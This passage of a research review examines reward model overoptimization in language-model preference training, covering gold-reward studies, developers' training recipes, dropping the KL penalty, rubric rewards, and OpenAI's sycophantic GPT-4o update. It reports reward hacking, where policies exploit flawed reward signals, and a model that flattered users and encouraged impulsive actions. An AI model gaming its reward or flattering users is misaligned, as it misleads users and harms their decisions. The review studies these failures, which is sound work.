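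The policies scored between 1,172 and 1,216, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56% for the best against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the 1,178 of the model they started from. The policy trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and one trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model came second.

Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual results. Measuring that accuracy only on a reward model's weakest categories of prompt worked slightly better, perhaps because training exploits any weak area. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but Frick and colleagues had picked popular models that scored well on that benchmark, so this is little evidence about weaker ones. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2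 to 0.95, even without correcting for the many metrics tried. Frick and colleagues also acknowledge that DPO on a fixed set of responses exploits a reward model's errors less than reinforcement learning does.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found one reason accuracy may not be enough for reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but the gradient depends on how far apart their scores are. If the likely responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the policy learns slowly even when the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores among the starting policy's responses. An eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum time.

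In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, they normalized all the reward models to a common scale. They built one perfectly accurate model by shrinking the gaps between gold rewards without changing their ranking. Training against it raised gold reward much more slowly than training against proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Across six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation isn't typical, because the compressed model was built to break the link with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

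These results concern the speed of early learning. With longer training, gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold reward, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. Under best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the ranking matters. A developer concerned about overoptimization should therefore still want accuracy, measured on the policy's own responses. The proxy trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate of the five on such responses (76%) but the least accurate on the policy's (59%), and Razin and colleagues report that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

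Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is too coarse, because errors differ in how they affect policy training. Some measures of the distance between two reward functions are more informative, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that they require the true reward, which is unavailable in RLHF.

### The limits of a gold reward

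Experiments with a gold reward model are well suited to measuring how a proxy trained on limited data diverges from the gold model that supplied its labels, and how that divergence depends on data, model size, or distance from the reference policy.

Gao and colleagues warned that they can't measure how the gold model differs from human judgment. If the gold model and the learned reward model both overrate long answers, a policy that exploits this seems to improve, and overoptimization looks milder than it is. Wang and colleagues' audit results show that the choice of evaluator can reverse a conclusion. The two-family minimum raised gold reward from 1.67 to 1.78 but lowered the win rate according to the judges from 0.666 to 0.614. Targeted audits left gold reward at 1.67 and raised the win rate to 0.731. On ordinary responses, the judges had agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs,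 so agreement before optimization is a poor guide to agreement afterwards. Because the judges are also language models, it isn't clear which evaluator was right.

The labels in these experiments are also unusually clean. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs whose gold scores differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, but human labelers disagree most on pairs of similar quality. Their gold models were several times larger than the proxies, but a developer may already be training against the best reward model available.

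Human votes avoid the problem of a flawed gold model, but Frick and colleagues collected them for only one finished policy per reward model, too few to show where quality peaked. Their results do offer a check on ArmoRM, which supplied the gold scores in Razin and colleagues' main experiments. It was among the nine reward models, and the policy trained on its rankings came fifth.

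## What large training runs use and show

Developers of large models often name the methods they used without testing what each one contributed. A technical report can show that a method was part of a successful training run, but showing that the method helped requires an ablation, which is a comparison run that leaves it out.

### Preference training in open models

Meta's Llama 3 is the largest well-documented case of repeated preference collection. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put its 405-billion-parameter model through six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from two models, and Meta retrained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. For DPO, it mainly used the latest batches, so that the pairs resembled what the current policy would write. It also discarded pairs in which the annotator only slightly preferred one response.

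In the final recipe, Meta used the reward model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, then fine-tuned on the winners instead of running reinforcement learning against the reward model. By the best-of-n formula, that is only 1.4 to 2.4 nats of optimization. The selection can accumulate over six rounds, but each round also had a reward model trained on newer comparisons. When Meta filtered training examples, the reward model and a prompted Llama model often gave different quality ratings. Meta kept an example if either model rated it highly, which is the opposite of taking an ensemble's minimum.

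Meta set β to 0.1 for DPO and added 0.2 times the supervised loss on preferred responses, much as in RPO. The added loss was meant to preserve formatting and stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation and performed better, especially at following instructions. It did not measure separately how much the supervised loss or the repeated rounds contributed. Lambert argues in the newsletter Interconnects that teams choose such algorithms mostly for simplicity, so one shouldn't read much into their choices.

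Other developers have used similar recipes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training a Ling model of about 300 billion parameters with several iterations of DPO that included a supervised term. Its published comparison found that an extra DPO phase reduced formatting errors, but did not measure overoptimization. As recently as October 2026, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* described applying DPO to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

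*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a more informative comparison, though it also measures benchmark scores rather than overoptimization. The developers paired preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9. Supervised training on only the preferred responses instead lowered the score from 70.3 to 64.5. A supervised term like Llama 3's could therefore do harm when the preferred responses are no better than what the policy already writes. The developers also found that DPO worked best when they stopped it early.

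Google used averaging in Gemma 3, which has up to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of WARM, WARP and BOND, a method that trains a policy to imitate its own best-of-n responses. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models, code execution and known answers to mathematics problems. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 1,338 on Chatbot Arena and its predecessor scored 1,220, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 66%. Averaging is evidently compatible with a strong model, but the results don't show whether it delayed overoptimization, because Google changed much else between the two versions and its ablations cover topics such as attention layers and distillation.

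### Why developers dropped the KL penalty

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, developers have largely replaced learned reward models with automatic checks. The open Tülu 3 models, built on Llama 3.1, went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open reinforcement learning system that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, to avoid the hacking of reward models.

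The same system has no KL penalty. The argument is that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so there is little reason to penalize that movement. Ackermann and colleagues note that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without the penalty, and warn that this risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

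Baldo and colleagues, however, trained with a KL regularizer that they credit to Kimi K2.5. The two accounts are compatible if that regularizer limits the distance from the policy that generated the training samples, not from a fixed reference. In large runs, the copy of the policy that generates responses lags behind the copy being trained, and the two run on different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Lambert regards this mismatch as the main source of instability when training agents on long tasks. In TMax, a training recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, training was stable below five turns and became more unstable beyond ten. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omitted the penalty (β = 0).

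Newer methods ignore tokens on which the sampling policy and the current policy differ too much. This limits the size of each update but not how far the policy moves in total. The policies in Baldo and colleagues' runs still overoptimized.

DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper describes the training of R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the preliminary version, R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. For R1 itself, the second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so overoptimization of a learned reward still occurs at this scale. The paper supports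 limiting the number of steps trained against learned rewards, but it doesn't separate the effects of the penalty and the resets.

### What Olmo 3 shows without a penalty

*Olmo 3* reports that removing the KL penalty did not cause overoptimization or unstable training, but it gives no matched run with the penalty. The claim is also somewhat relevant to learned rewards, because about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the reasoning models were general chat. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each response to those prompts between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer for comparison.

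The final results are mixed. The next table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rates) and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, after DPO | AlpacaEval 2, final | AIME 2025, after DPO | AIME 2025, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 50.6% | 52.1% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 43.3% | 40.9% | 20.4% | 32.5% |
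| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 69.7% | 59.8% | 23.3% | 57.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model lost ten points in chat while its mathematics improved greatly. The drop may come from overoptimizing the judge's score or from training on so much mathematics and code, and the final scores alone can't show which.

A separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model gives clearer evidence. When the developers trained it only on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit, its scores on a benchmark of such constraints rose but its AlpacaEval scores fell. Checkable rewards can therefore be overoptimized too, because a response can meet every constraint and still be a poor answer. When the developers trained on a mixture of mathematics, code, constraints and chat, the model reached similar scores on the constraints and its AlpacaEval scores stayed high.

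The mixed run earned less training reward in each domain than runs devoted to that domain, yet did at least as well on the benchmarks. The developers suggest that mixing reduces overoptimization. But part of the difference in training reward may arise because a mixed run spends less time on each domain for the same number of steps.

### Written rubrics and the remaining role of reward models

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, some developers now write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a language model grade each response against it. Baldo and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Kimi among the users of rubric-based rewards.

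A rubric is still a proxy, and *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two ways it can fail. A criterion may contain a loophole, or the rubric may omit a fault that the policy later develops. The paper addresses both by updating the rubrics during training, which is analogous to collecting fresh human comparisons.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how serious the problem can be. The paper trained models on rubrics and scored the appropriateness of their answers to health questions that were not in the training data. Ordinary rubric training lowered the score from 54.1 to 26.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 62.5 to 29.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores to 66.3 and 75.6, so the questions were within the models' abilities.

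A KL penalty did not solve this. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 left the 4-billion-parameter model's appropriateness about the same, while its answers covered less of the desired content. At β = 0.04, the penalty avoided most of the damage by preventing most of the learning. Even with the paper's improved rubrics, the model's appropriateness was 53.6, compared with 54.1 before training, and its content score rose only from 26.6 to 28.4.

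Baldo and colleagues argue that preference reward models remain valuable for counseling and creative writing because they can capture qualities that people recognize but can't easily write down. Experts have this difficulty too. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared, calibrated rubric. General chat training also still uses learned preferences, through reward models in Gemma 3 and through DPO in the other models above.

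### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

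The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how training incorporated memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and the A/B tests probably shared a bias with the new reward, since both depended on how users reacted to responses. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the other results, and later called this the wrong decision.

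OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to interactive testing and let some users try updates early. These changes concern evaluation and release, not the optimizer. OpenAI published no reward curves, signal weights or comparison without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear whether training went too far on an otherwise useful reward or the new mix of signals was a bad target from the start.

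### Evidence by scale

The next table sets documented use beside the largest direct comparison among the studies discussed so far. Sizes are those of the policy.

| Method | Largest comparison | Result | Use in large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 8B, Beigi and colleagues | Prevented 25% to 41% of the rise in three exploits | InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1-Zero; dropped for Olmo 3 |
| Reference resets with a gold reward | 2.8B, Ackermann and colleagues | Win rate of 76.4%, against 68.5% with a fixed reference | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
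| Averaged reward models | 2B, Fu and colleagues | Win rate of 60.7%, against 0.1% for an unshaped single model | Gemma 3, up to 27B |
| Averaged policies | 7B, Ramé and colleagues | Raters preferred them; no gold reward | Gemma 3, up to 27B |
| Ensemble mean | 8B, Beigi and colleagues | Prevented 31% to 61% of the rise in three exploits | None documented |
| Sigmoid reward | 9B, Fu and colleagues | Prevented a collapse under PPO | None documented |
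| Gradient regularization | 3B, Ackermann and colleagues | Win rate of 59.2%, against 52.8% for a KL penalty | None documented |
| Fresh comparisons | 52B, Anthropic | Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with them | Llama 3, six rounds at 405B |
| DPO with a supervised term | About 7B, Liu and colleagues | Preferred to DPO in 54% to 56% of cases | Llama 3 405B, Ling 300B |
| Evolving penalties | 35B, Baldo and colleagues | Final counseling score of 3.80, against 3.37 | None documented |

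Fresh comparisons have the strongest evidence at scale, although Anthropic's test mixed them with best-of-n samples. Uncertainty penalties, reward shaping and gradient regularization appear to have no public evidence from policies much above 10 billion parameters. Developers may use these methods without reporting it, or may have tried them and found no benefit.

Published evidence is scarcest for the leading commercial models. No 2026 document from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google appears to include an ablation of any of these methods in training against a learned preference reward.
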